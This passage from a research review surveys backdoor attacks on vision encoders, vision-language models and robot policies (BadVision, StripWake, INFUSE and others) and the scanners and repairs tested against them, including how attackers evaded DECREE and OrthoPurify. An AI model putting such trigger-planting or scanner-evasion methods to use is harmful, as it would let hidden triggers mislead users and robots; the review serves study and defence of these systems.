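BadEncoder worked on MiniGPT-4, which uses the EVA encoder, but failed on LLaVA-1.5, where it damaged the CLIP encoder. LLaVA's captioning score on ordinary COCO photographs fell from 91.2 to 3.5, a drop any user would have noticed. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, which is smaller than EVA, couldn't learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. Their own attack, BadVision, needs a smaller change to the encoder because the optimised trigger already brings an image's features closer to the target's. Without trigger optimisation, BadVision reached a similarity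 of only 0.66 on CLIP.

### Fluent descriptions of the wrong picture

In one example, an unaltered LLaVA described a white and purple bus at a bus stop. With the trigger and the altered encoder, it described a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, in a museum. The language model itself was unaltered, and its description was reasonable given the embeddings it received. It can also answer follow-up questions consistently. In another example, the image showed a driver's view of vehicles waiting at a red light. When the trigger was added, the model answered that the driver could keep going because the image showed a car driving down a tree-lined road.

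These are single examples that Liu and Zhang selected, and the second is a chat with LLaVA rather than a test of a driving system. But they show how this attack differs from most earlier attacks on vision-language models, which teach the model to insert a fixed sentence into its answers. A user would probably be suspicious if the same odd sentence appeared under many pictures, but she is less likely to question a plausible description, particularly if she can't see the picture herself.

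Liu and Zhang also moved the altered encoder from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter version. The success rate was again 100% on 2,000 pictures, with no further training by the attacker. For comparison, they tested ImgTrojan, which poisons the examples used to train the language model to follow instructions. ImgTrojan succeeded 86.3% of the time on the smaller model and 65.7% on the larger one, and an attacker would have to repeat the poisoning for each version. Making the BadVision encoder took eight hours and 27.2 GB of GPU memory.

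### Answers to questions, and the untargeted variant

Liu and Zhang made an untargeted variant for attackers who want the model's output to be wrong but don't care what it is. It pushes the embedding of a triggered picture away from the embedding of the same picture without the trigger. It also pushes the embeddings of triggered pictures away from one another, so that they don't gather at a single point. Training took two hours.

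The table compares the two variants on LLaVA-1.5. The first three rows are CIDEr scores, which measure how well a caption's wording matches human-written captions, not the percentage of captions that are correct. The last two rows give question-answering accuracy.

| Test | Clean encoder | BadVision, no trigger | BadVision, trigger | Untargeted, no trigger | Untargeted, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
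| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 83.4 | 0.4 |
| GQA questions | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% | 62.4% | 0.3% |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% | 77.6% | 0.5% |

Without the trigger, the untargeted encoder gave slightly better captions than the original. BadVision lost almost nothing on questions but four to five points on captions, which a developer comparing several encoders might notice.

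When the trigger was present, LLaVA under the BadVision attack still answered about 35% of questions correctly, even though the attack in effect replaced the picture with a different one. More than a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and its accuracy on those was 54%, close to guessing. Its accuracy on open questions was 14.73%. Under the untargeted variant, the model scored far below guessing because it often gave unusable answers, such as "The word", "Nothing" or a string of random letters. The untargeted variant is therefore more destructive than BadVision but also much easier to notice.

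Liu and Zhang don't report how the untargeted trigger affects a clean encoder. Since they optimise the trigger on the clean encoder before changing any weights, some of the damage may come from the trigger alone.

The MiniGPT-4 results show why captioning success rate shouldn't be the only measure of an attack. BadVision controlled 98.8% of the model's captions, but the trigger lowered accuracy on VQAv2 only from 29.0% to 25.6%. The clean model scored only 26.8%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

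### BadVision after fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean Flickr pictures for three passes to see whether the backdoor survives further training. The supplement to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* reports success rates after fine-tuning of 94.7%, 94.0% and 93.8% on three datasets. Similarity to the target image fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

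The fine-tuning used 90,000 training examples (three passes over 30,000 pictures), less than a tenth of the million in the longest TransTroj and BadCLIP++ tests. The supplement doesn't give the learning rate or the loss. The test also trained the encoder alone. When a developer trains an encoder together with a language model, the training signal comes from the language model's answers and may change the patch embeddings differently.

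Liu and Zhang concede that websites often resize or compress uploaded pictures, which may destroy a faint trigger. This is a problem for an attacker who posts a picture online and waits for somebody to use it, but not for one who can send a file directly to the model.

### Why poisoned captions give less control

An attacker who can only add pictures and captions to the training data does not choose the embeddings directly. Liu and Zhang tested two such attacks on two smaller CLIP encoders: one by Carlini and Terzis, and BadCLIP by Liang and colleagues. They measured how similar pictures with the trigger became to one target image.

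| Encoder (pictures from COCO) | Clean | Carlini and Terzis | BadCLIP (Liang et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.244 |

The largest increase in similarity was about 0.03, while BadVision raised it by 0.56 on a larger CLIP encoder. The contrastive loss explains much of the difference. It trains an encoder to match a triggered picture to a caption such as "a cat lying on a rug", which fits thousands of pictures that differ in the cat's colour, the rug's pattern and the background. CLIP also compares the caption with one embedding for the whole picture, so the poisoned pairs affect the patch embeddings only indirectly.

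Data poisoning may still harm vision-language models despite this result. The two attacks try to link a trigger to a concept, but Liu and Zhang measured whether the triggered pictures came to resemble one particular photograph. Two ordinary photographs of cats may not be very similar by this measure either. A more direct test would be to build LLaVA on a poisoned encoder and count how often its captions mention a cat, but Liu and Zhang report no such test for these attacks.

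### Backdoors in the connector or the language model

An attacker can also tamper with only the parts that follow the encoder. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) change only the connector. Their attack, StripWake, exploits a common way to save computation, in which the company running a model discards most of the visual tokens and keeps those that seem important. NVIDIA, Intel and Tencent all offer software for this.

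StripWake's trigger is strong noise on 5% of the patches, or 29 of the 576 patches into which LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture. If compression keeps only 64 tokens, including all 29 noisy ones, the noisy tokens' share of the visual input rises from 5% to 45%. The attacker trains the connector on clean and triggered pictures, each with all tokens and with a reduced set, so that the model prints a fixed message only when the picture has the trigger and tokens are missing.

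On LLaVA-1.5, the attack's success rate for COCO captions was 0.26% with all tokens and between 92% and 100% with seven compression methods, none of which the attacker had used in training. On the 4-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3-VL, the rate was about 81% for methods that discard tokens before the language model and 96% for methods that discard them inside it. As with a fine-tuning-activated backdoor, testing the released model without compression would reveal very little. But here the deployer activates the backdoor by turning on compression, and the weights never change after release.

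Somebody who downloads the complete model gets this backdoor, but somebody who takes only its CLIP encoder and trains a new connector does not, because Zhang and colleagues never changed CLIP's weights. BadVision does alter the encoder's weights, so a new connector and a new language model give no protection against it, but replacing the encoder removes the altered weights.

A clean encoder can also carry an attack on a backdoored language model. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from a language model that gives a harmful answer whenever a trigger word appears in the text. They compute a small change to a picture that makes one of its visual tokens closely match the embedding of that word. The altered picture sets off the backdoor even though the question contains no trigger and the encoder is unmodified. To compute the change, the attacker needs to know the trigger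 word and have the model's weights. A model that misbehaves on a particular picture may therefore have a clean encoder. To find out, an investigator would have to test the encoder with a different language model.

### INFUSE and robot policies

A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into robot movements. Developers release general-purpose models, and users fine-tune them on demonstrations from their own robots. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack meant to survive that fine-tuning.

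The attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy of the model on several tasks and records how much each part changes. Zhou and colleagues combine three measures: the average change in the part's weights, the same change with more emphasis on weights that affect the loss, and the change in the part's output on identical inputs. In OpenVLA, an open robot model with seven billion parameters, the image encoder, the connector and the main body of the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and process the robot's joint positions.

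The attacker then trains only these stable parts, using ordinary demonstrations and poisoned ones in which a trigger object, such as a blue mug, is in the scene and the robot makes the wrong movements. After the user's clean fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, was 95.3% when the attacker had trained only the stable parts, 42.2% for the whole model, and 10.8% for only the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

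The main comparison is with BadVLA, an earlier attack that changes the model's internal features instead of teaching it wrong movements.

| Robot model | Test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO, simulated | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO, simulated | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B | SimplerEnv, simulated | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA | Real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BadVLA, which assumes the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and remove it, so BadVLA's low figures reflect conditions it wasn't designed for.

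"Attack success" also has an unusual meaning here. Let $S$ be the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. The researchers define the attack success rate as

$$\left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{attacked, trigger}}}{S_{\text{clean, trigger}}}\right) \cdot \frac{S_{\text{attacked, no trigger}}}{S_{\text{clean, no trigger}}}$$

with a ceiling of 100%. The first factor measures how much the trigger object reduces the robot's ability to do its job, and the second lowers the score if the attack has also harmed normal performance. Neither checks whether the robot made the movement the attacker wanted.

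On the real arm, the distinction matters because even the clean model usually failed.

| Task | Clean model, trigger present | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger present | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 45% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

On average, the trigger reduced the attacked model's task completion from about 28% to about 5%. A user whose robot already fails seven times in ten might not connect the extra failures with a mug on the table. The physical trigger is an advantage over BadVision's faint pattern. In simulation, INFUSE still had a success rate of 87.5% after heavy JPEG compression of the camera images.

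### Whether INFUSE is a backdoor in the encoder

In INFUSE, the attacker trains the image encoder together with the connector and the language model. Zhou and colleagues report no test in which only the encoder is altered. The backdoor might depend on a change in how the encoder represents the blue mug, a change in how the language model responds to that representation, or both. A clean encoder can already represent a blue mug, so the attack may not need to change the encoder.

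INFUSE therefore shows that a backdoor in a complete robot model can survive a user's fine-tuning, but not that a backdoor in an encoder would pass to a new policy built on it. To test that, researchers could move the altered encoder into a clean copy of OpenVLA and see whether the mug still disrupts the robot, then put a clean encoder into the altered model and repeat the test.

The measurements from the attacker's first step are more directly relevant to encoders. If fine-tuning a robot model hardly changes the encoder's weights or outputs, the drift $D$ in the inheritance condition may be small, and a backdoor in the encoder could survive even if the user never froze it. But Zhou and colleagues took these measurements on ordinary inputs, and the encoder's output can drift further on a triggered image.

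### Larger systems, joint training and combined encoders

None of these experiments involves a large commercial system. The largest model that Liu and Zhang attacked has 13 billion parameters, and both of their language models date from 2023. Size alone would not protect a newer model if the patch embeddings were identical, but a more capable model might be more sensitive to the differences that remain at a similarity of 0.85. Its output might be a description that mixes two scenes, or a warning that something is wrong with the image.

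Joint training is the more important gap if most developers now train the encoder and language model together. Clean data would still not directly train against the backdoor, but the encoder could change much more than it did over Liu and Zhang's 90,000 examples. An experiment could train two copies of a LLaVA-style model with every weight unfrozen, one starting from a BadVision encoder and one from the original, and test the same trigger on both. The second copy would be used to measure how much of any remaining effect comes from the trigger pattern itself rather than the backdoor.

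Some models combine several encoders, as OpenVLA does with DINOv2 and SigLIP. If an attacker has altered only one of them, the language model receives embeddings of the Mona Lisa from that encoder and embeddings of a bus from the other. A trigger optimised for one encoder may have little effect on the other, and the experiments don't show which picture the model would describe. INFUSE attacks OpenVLA but doesn't answer this question, because its attacker treats the two encoders as a single part and trains both.

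## Tests of detecting and repairing a backdoored encoder

Researchers have tested methods for scanning a downloaded encoder of uncertain origin before building on it, checking each image that reaches the finished system, and retraining the encoder to try to remove any backdoor. No scanner can find every backdoor that theorists know how to construct, but attacks on real encoders often leave traces that a scanner can look for.

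### Scanners made for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier assign every picture to a given class, and repeats the search for each class. In a backdoored classifier, the target class usually needs a much smaller pattern than the others, because the classifier already assigns pictures containing the trigger to that class. Neural Cleanse converts the difference into an anomaly score and reports a backdoor if the score exceeds 2.

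Neural Cleanse checks each class of a classifier for signs of a backdoor. An encoder has no classes, so the defender must first train a classifier on it and scan that. When Jia and colleagues did this with encoders altered by BadEncoder, the anomaly scores stayed below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor. They also tried MNTD, which trains a second network on examples of clean and backdoored models to tell them apart, but it did no better than chance.

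Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that the choice of classifier further complicates detection. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR10 encoder, using a house number with the digit one as the reference image. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, which looks for neurons that push every picture towards one class.

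| Classifier for | Has the target class | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 photographs | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor in the house-number classifier, though Neural Cleanse only barely did, and both missed it in the other two classifiers. A defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's target class and collect labelled pictures for a task that includes it. MNTD doesn't require this guess, but it takes far more computing time. It is trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, and Feng and colleagues report that making one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes 48 hours. At that rate, training 4,096 encoders one after another would take about 22 years.

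Feng and colleagues add that a zero-shot system has no trained classifier to scan. That may be too pessimistic, because the sentences describing the classes act as a linear classifier, and a defender could write her own sentences and scan the classifier they form. She would still have to include a sentence for the attacker's target class.

### How DECREE scans an encoder

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan the encoder directly, without classes or labels. Most attacks have the side effect of giving triggered pictures nearly identical embeddings, and DECREE relies on this. In a clean CIFAR10 encoder, the embeddings of random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and adding the attacker's trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target can therefore search for any small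 pattern that has this effect.

DECREE combines a picture $x$ with a pattern $p$ using a mask $a$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,p$$

Where $a$ is 0 the picture is unchanged, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search starts from a random mask and pattern and adds them to a batch of unlabelled pictures. With $f$ for the encoder and $s$ for cosine similarity, it then adjusts both step by step to solve

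$$\min_{a,\,p}\ \sum_{\text{pixels}} a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\; s\big(f(x'_i),\, f(x'_j)\big) > 0.99$$

Any encoder would give all pictures the same embedding if one pattern covered them completely, so a pattern that does this suggests a backdoor only if it is small. DECREE divides the size of the final mask by the largest possible size, which gives roughly the share of the picture that the pattern covers, and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. BadEncoder's white square covers 9.8% of a small picture, just under this limit, although the search may find a smaller pattern that works equally well.

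Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders with backdoors planted through captions about the digit one. They attribute the misses to the variety of captions, which leaves the triggered embeddings less tightly clustered than a single reference image does. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also separated clean from backdoored encoders when the defender lacked the training data and used STL-10 photographs instead.

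All of these encoders were ResNets, and most of the backdoors were very strong. Feng and colleagues included a backdoor with a reference image only if it succeeded at least 99% of the time, and one planted through captions only if its z-score was above 2.5. Weaker backdoors might have been harder to detect.

Two false alarms among 111 clean encoders is a low rate for someone checking a single download, but not for someone scanning a whole model hub. If one encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor (a hypothetical figure), scanning 1,000 encoders would produce about 18 false alarms for one real backdoor.

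### Attacks that DECREE misses

Feng and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner, DECREE. They added a term to BadEncoder's loss that penalises similarity among triggered pictures, while the rest of the loss still pulls them towards the target. DECREE's result rose to 0.14, too high for it to detect the backdoor, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The paper gives these success rates for STL-10 photographs, although the reference image was a house number. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't easily combine a high success rate with concealment. But a 70% success rate would be enough for many attackers, and the test covered only one encoder and one strength of penalty.

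DRUPE spreads out the triggered embeddings to avoid detection. The inheritance condition allows this because it doesn't require the embeddings to be identical. Spreading them out doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, since DRUPE did better than BadEncoder in Chen and colleagues' tests.

A faint trigger that covers the whole picture avoids DECREE in a different way, because DECREE searches for a pattern that covers only a small part of the picture. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may fail on such triggers. INACTIVE uses a whole-picture trigger that people can't see. BadVision's trigger is also faint, and its decoys are the kind of pattern that DECREE's search produces.

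Later defences against DRUPE and BadVision rely on other signs, either in the encoder's weights or in how one picture's embedding changes when the picture is altered.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

A user who can't tell whether her encoder has a backdoor can still try to recognise triggered pictures. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct pictures from their embeddings. If a triggered stop sign has the embedding of a priority-road sign, the reconstruction won't look much like the original, and DeDe rejects the picture. PatchProcessing removes and shuffles parts of a picture and checks whether the classifier's label changes. BDetCLIP works only with a paired text encoder. It rewrites the class descriptions and checks how much the picture's similarity to them changes, on the theory that the change is smaller for a triggered picture than for an ordinary one.

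BackdoorIDS, a method by Huang and colleagues, needs only the encoder and the image being tested. It divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one at a time in random order until three quarters are hidden, computing an embedding after each step. The embedding of an ordinary image changes gradually, while that of an image containing a trigger barely changes at first and then jumps.

To recognise the jump, BackdoorIDS multiplies the average distance between the first five embeddings by a fixed factor to get a radius. It then groups embeddings linked by distances smaller than the radius. If there is more than one group, the picture probably has a trigger. For example, suppose the factor is 50 and a triggered picture's first five embeddings are 0.001 apart on average. The radius is 0.05, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two groups. If an ordinary picture's first five embeddings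 are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.5 and the whole sequence stays in one group.

Huang and colleagues compared three methods on test sets in which 5% of the pictures had the trigger. In each cell, the first number is the share of triggered pictures caught, and the second is the share of clean pictures wrongly rejected.

| Attack | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.32% / 22.73% | 89.01% / 18.50% | 95.78% / 17.38% |
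| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 74.66% / 25.13% | 69.94% / 20.94% | 82.75% / 19.18% |
| BadCLIP (Liang et al.), ResNet-50 | 63.11% / 31.84% | 70.20% / 25.26% | 93.08% / 28.38% |
| BadCLIP (Liang et al.), transformer | 82.97% / 26.78% | 55.12% / 27.97% | 95.84% / 25.76% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.00% / 27.54% | 7.00% / 29.68% | 97.00% / 23.78% |

BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered pictures in every row, including those from both attacks designed to avoid scanners. However, Huang and colleagues, who built BackdoorIDS, ran the comparison, and it may understate DeDe's performance. DeDe depends on how closely its decoder's training pictures match the encoder's training data, and they trained the decoder only on STL-10 photographs.

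BackdoorIDS missed about 17% of DRUPE's triggered images, but the backdoor worked on fewer than half of those. Filtering lowered DRUPE's success rate from 83.05% to 7.59%. The other attacks had success rates between 3% and 7% after filtering.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Out of 1,000 pictures in the BadEncoder test, 50 have the trigger and BackdoorIDS catches about 48 of them, but it also rejects about 165 clean ones. More than three quarters of its alarms are therefore false, even though one picture in 20 is an attack, surely a far higher rate than most systems will face. If each rejected picture counts as an error, accuracy falls from 79.11% to 65.69% in this test, and from 61.39% to 46.92% for BadCLIP on the transformer. Two rival methods that clean pictures with diffusion models instead of rejecting them mostly kept slightly more accuracy, but BadVision still succeeded 44% of the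 time against one and 82% against the other.

Huang and colleagues report that averaging over more of the early embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggered pictures than the rival methods. A user would have to choose how many to average without knowing the attack. The factor also needs adjusting, and Huang and colleagues used 5 for the small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. On LLaVA-1.5, the check added 3.2 seconds per picture to the 9.9 seconds the model needed to answer.

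An attacker who knew the method could try to train an encoder whose embeddings move away from the target gradually as the trigger disappears, leaving no jump to detect. Huang and colleagues' main experiments use existing attacks, none of which is designed to do this.

### Retraining CLIP without knowing the trigger

Repair methods can be used without first detecting a backdoor. CleanCLIP continues CLIP's training on clean image-caption pairs and adds a loss term that pulls each image's embedding towards that of a heavily altered copy, and does the same for captions. This is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target's captions.

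*Perturb and Recover* argues that CleanCLIP works best on triggers that resemble the alterations it makes to images. Researchers often test it on patches of random noise, which probably resemble something those alterations already include. The paper therefore introduces triggers made of stripes, triangles and text. With a striped patch, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time before repair and 62.3% after CleanCLIP. Giving more weight to CleanCLIP's additional loss term lowered clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. Adding stripes to the alterations allowed CleanCLIP to remove a striped trigger but not one made of text, so a defender would have to anticipate the attacker's design.

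The paper's own method, PAR, uses no heavy alterations. It pushes the embeddings of clean pictures and captions away from those that the suspect model gave them, while the ordinary CLIP loss restores accuracy. For pictures, with $f_0$ for the suspect encoder and $f$ for the one in repair, the distance is

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_x\; |f(x) - f_0(x)|^2 = 2 - 2\operatorname{mean}_x\; s\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

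PAR measures the distance $S$ between the new and old image embeddings. If their average similarity falls to 0.8, for example, $S$ is 0.4. PAR subtracts the average of $S$ and the corresponding distance for captions from the CLIP loss. Each distance stops counting once it exceeds a threshold, and when both have, only the CLIP loss matters.

The table gives attack success rates before and after repair. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman designed RoCLIP to protect CLIP during its original training.

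| Trigger | Before | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 57% to about 53% with both CleanCLIP and PAR, and to 47% or 48% with RoCLIP. PAR is the best of the three in every row, but its repair is incomplete, since the attack using a plain text watermark still succeeded 18.1% of the time. The defender used 250,000 clean pairs, 1/1,600 of CLIP's original training set. Captioned pictures from an image generator also worked, which helps users who have no clean data they trust.

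PAR deliberately causes the drift described in the inheritance analysis, but it measures that drift only on clean pictures. If a backdoor relies on units that clean pictures don't activate, the clean embeddings could move far while the triggered ones stay near the target. The experiments also planted each backdoor in an already trained CLIP model, and one learned during the original training might be harder to remove. Because PAR changes the embeddings, a user who has already trained a classifier or a connector on the old ones would probably have to retrain it.

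CleanCLIP hardly weakened BadCLIP, the attack by Liang and colleagues. The striped and text triggers still matter because an attacker can make them without access to the model.

In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) present EftCLIP, which tries to find the affected class before retraining. The suspect CLIP lists the objects in a picture, and a separate segmentation model, which outlines objects, checks the list. If CLIP lists an umbrella but the segmentation model finds no matching region, EftCLIP treats the mismatch as a possible trigger. It then assembles a smaller set of clean pairs in which the affected classes are more common. In tests with 500 and 1,000 triggered pictures, it detected 87.4% to 90.1% of them. Hossain and colleagues give no false-alarm rate with these figures. The retraining uses CleanCLIP's settings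 and alterations, so stripes and text may be a problem here too.

### Comparing the weights with the original

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, look for the backdoor in the weights. They designed their method, OrthoPurify, mainly for vision-language models in which an attacker has fine-tuned the connector but not the encoder.

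Let $W_0$ be the original weights of one layer, $W$ the suspect weights, and $\Delta W = W - W_0$ the change between them. OrthoPurify extracts the ten directions that account for most of this change. It then fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and extracts ten directions from that change as well. Most directions in the suspect update are close to ones that clean training also produces. In six attacks on LLaVA-1.5's connector, these were less than 30° apart, but one direction was always more than 70° from anything in the clean update. OrthoPurify treats directions beyond 50° as part of the backdoor, collects them in a matrix $D$, and removes the change along them:

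$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The repair reduced the success rate of connector backdoors to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the rate above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA's captions.

OrthoPurify has also been tested on one attack that backdoors only the encoder, BadVision. With the connector and the language model unaltered, OrthoPurify reduced the attack's success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, and caption quality rose slightly. The target appears in 2.73% of captions even without an attack, so little of the backdoor was left. OrthoPurify also removed two backdoors planted in the encoder and the connector together. The method therefore isn't limited to connectors, but one encoder-only attack is a small sample.

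The larger obstacle to using OrthoPurify is that the defender needs the original weights. If somebody has altered a public encoder such as CLIP, a user who has the original can use that instead. For a similar reason, Yang and colleagues' attacker changes only the connector, since a comparison with the released weights would expose any other change. OrthoPurify is more useful when the altered version also contains training that the user wants to keep, for instance on medical images. It can't help against a dishonest provider who trained the encoder from scratch, because no clean original exists.

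Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and penalises any change outside the directions of clean training. With a weak penalty, the backdoor succeeded at least 93% of the time before repair and 0% after it. With a stronger penalty, the backdoor failed even without repair. But the defender in this test had lowered the limit from 50° to 20°, which a real defender would have to do before knowing what kind of attacker she faced. The test also used a connector backdoor, so it doesn't show how well the repair would work against an adapted attack on an encoder.

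### Backdoors that are inactive when scanned

The timing of a test matters when fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences on Poison-then-Hide, most of them on a ResNet-50 with aerial photographs as the user's task. DECREE flagged none of the five released encoders or the five models that users had fine-tuned from them, which isn't surprising because the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned models, but the real target wasn't among the five classes it ranked most suspicious, so the detection was probably correct by chance. Neither scanner flagged any of ten clean models.

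MIMIC is a repair method that trains the suspect encoder to reproduce the embeddings and attention patterns of a clean reference encoder. Jin and colleagues tested it with a clean reference and with a pruned model in its place. They also tested Fine-Pruning, which removes the units that respond least to clean images. They followed each repair with another round of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Repair | Applied to | Success after repair | Success after more fine-tuning |
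|---|---|---|---|
| None | Released encoder | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Fine-Pruning | Released encoder | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released encoder | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released encoder | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-Pruning | User's fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | User's fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | User's fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% |

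Jin and colleagues report that MIMIC brings the attack's success rate below 4% on all the backdoored models. This is not evidence of a repair for the released encoder, because its rate was already 0.01% beforehand. The last column is more informative. It shows that MIMIC cut the success rate from 87.05% to 19.93% with a clean reference encoder and to 47.49% with a pruned one, though the 47.49% figure has a confidence interval of ±25 points. MIMIC did best with a clean reference on a model that the user had already fine-tuned. However, a user with a clean reference encoder could often build on that encoder instead.

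Fine-Pruning also lowered the accuracy of the user's model from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further fine-tuning restored the accuracy but brought back more than half of the backdoor's effect. For this kind of attack, a low attack success rate measured right after a repair is therefore poor evidence that the repair worked.

MARTINI, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, left the attack's success rate at 99.85% and reduced accuracy to about 62%. After more fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked 81.50% of the time. Jin and colleagues say they applied MARTINI to a fine-tuned model, but their starting figures, 92.21% accuracy and 99.51% attack success, are those of the encoder before the hiding stage.

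DeDe reduced the attack's success rate on the ResNet-50 from 87.05% to 17.68%, but only by rejecting most pictures, both clean and triggered. It kept 21.19% of clean pictures. The attack succeeded on 95.56% of the triggered pictures that DeDe kept, which implies that DeDe kept about 18.5% of triggered pictures. Rejecting four in five pictures at random would have worked almost as well.

The exception is CLIP-Inspector, a method for CLIP models that users have adapted with prompt learning. It reconstructs a possible trigger using images from outside the user's task, then retrains a suspicious model against that trigger. Jin and colleagues adapted it to full fine-tuning and ran it on five CLIP models with the Poison-then-Hide backdoor. It flagged all five. After the repair, accuracy was 95.07% and the attack's success rate had fallen to 2.15%, which is chance level for this task, so the trigger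 no longer had a measurable effect.

The repair is stronger evidence than the detection. Jin and colleagues don't report how many clean CLIP models CLIP-Inspector flags, and a scanner that flagged every model would also score five out of five. But the repair disabled the attacker's real trigger, which the defender never saw. Jin and colleagues don't say whether the backdoor returns after another round of fine-tuning, as it did with MIMIC. The models in this test must have been fine-tuned already, because the released CLIP encoder recognised only about 2% of the aerial photographs. The result therefore supports checking a model after it has been adapted, but it is little evidence that checking the downloaded encoder would work.

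Dormant Backdoor and BadBone are both hard to detect by scanning the released encoder for a working trigger. Dormant Backdoor's trigger hardly works before adaptation. Because the attack targets CLIP, CLIP-Inspector is an obvious method to try on the adapted models. For BadBone, the user would have to scan the model together with the border she has learned. An easier clue is the altered model's ImageNet accuracy, which is lower than the original's published figure.

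### What each method needs

The last column of the table covers only attackers who changed their method to get past the defence in that row. It leaves out attacks that happened to evade the defence.

| Method | What the defender needs | Attacks in the tests | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A trained classifier that includes the target class, and pictures for its task | BadEncoder, Poison-then-Hide | No |
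| DECREE | The encoder's weights and unlabelled pictures | BadEncoder, poisoned captions, Poison-then-Hide | Yes, and evaded it at 69.9% success |
| DeDe | The encoder, and pictures for training a decoder | BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP (Liang et al.), BadVision, Poison-then-Hide | No |
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder and the picture to check | BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP (Liang et al.), BadVision | No |
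| CleanCLIP | Clean image-caption pairs, 100,000 or more in these tests | Noise, stripes and text; BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ (Liang et al.) | Yes, with stripes and text that largely survived |
| PAR | 250,000 clean pairs, real or generated | Noise, stripes and text | No |
| EftCLIP | A segmentation model and clean pairs | Visible patches and invisible warping | No |
| OrthoPurify | The original weights and 64 clean examples | BadVision; backdoors in the connector, with or without the encoder | Yes, on a connector, without success |
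| MIMIC | A clean reference encoder or a substitute | Poison-then-Hide | No |
| CLIP-Inspector | An adapted CLIP model and pictures from outside the task | Poison-then-Hide | No |

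## What has been observed in released models, datasets and model hubs

Researchers planted nearly every backdoor studied in experiments so far, so those experiments can't show how many people a real backdoor would reach or whether one already exists. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing trained models. Wu, Yang and colleagues counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, more than 700,000 of them less than six months old (*Learning From the Best*, 2026).

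### How concentrated the use of encoders is

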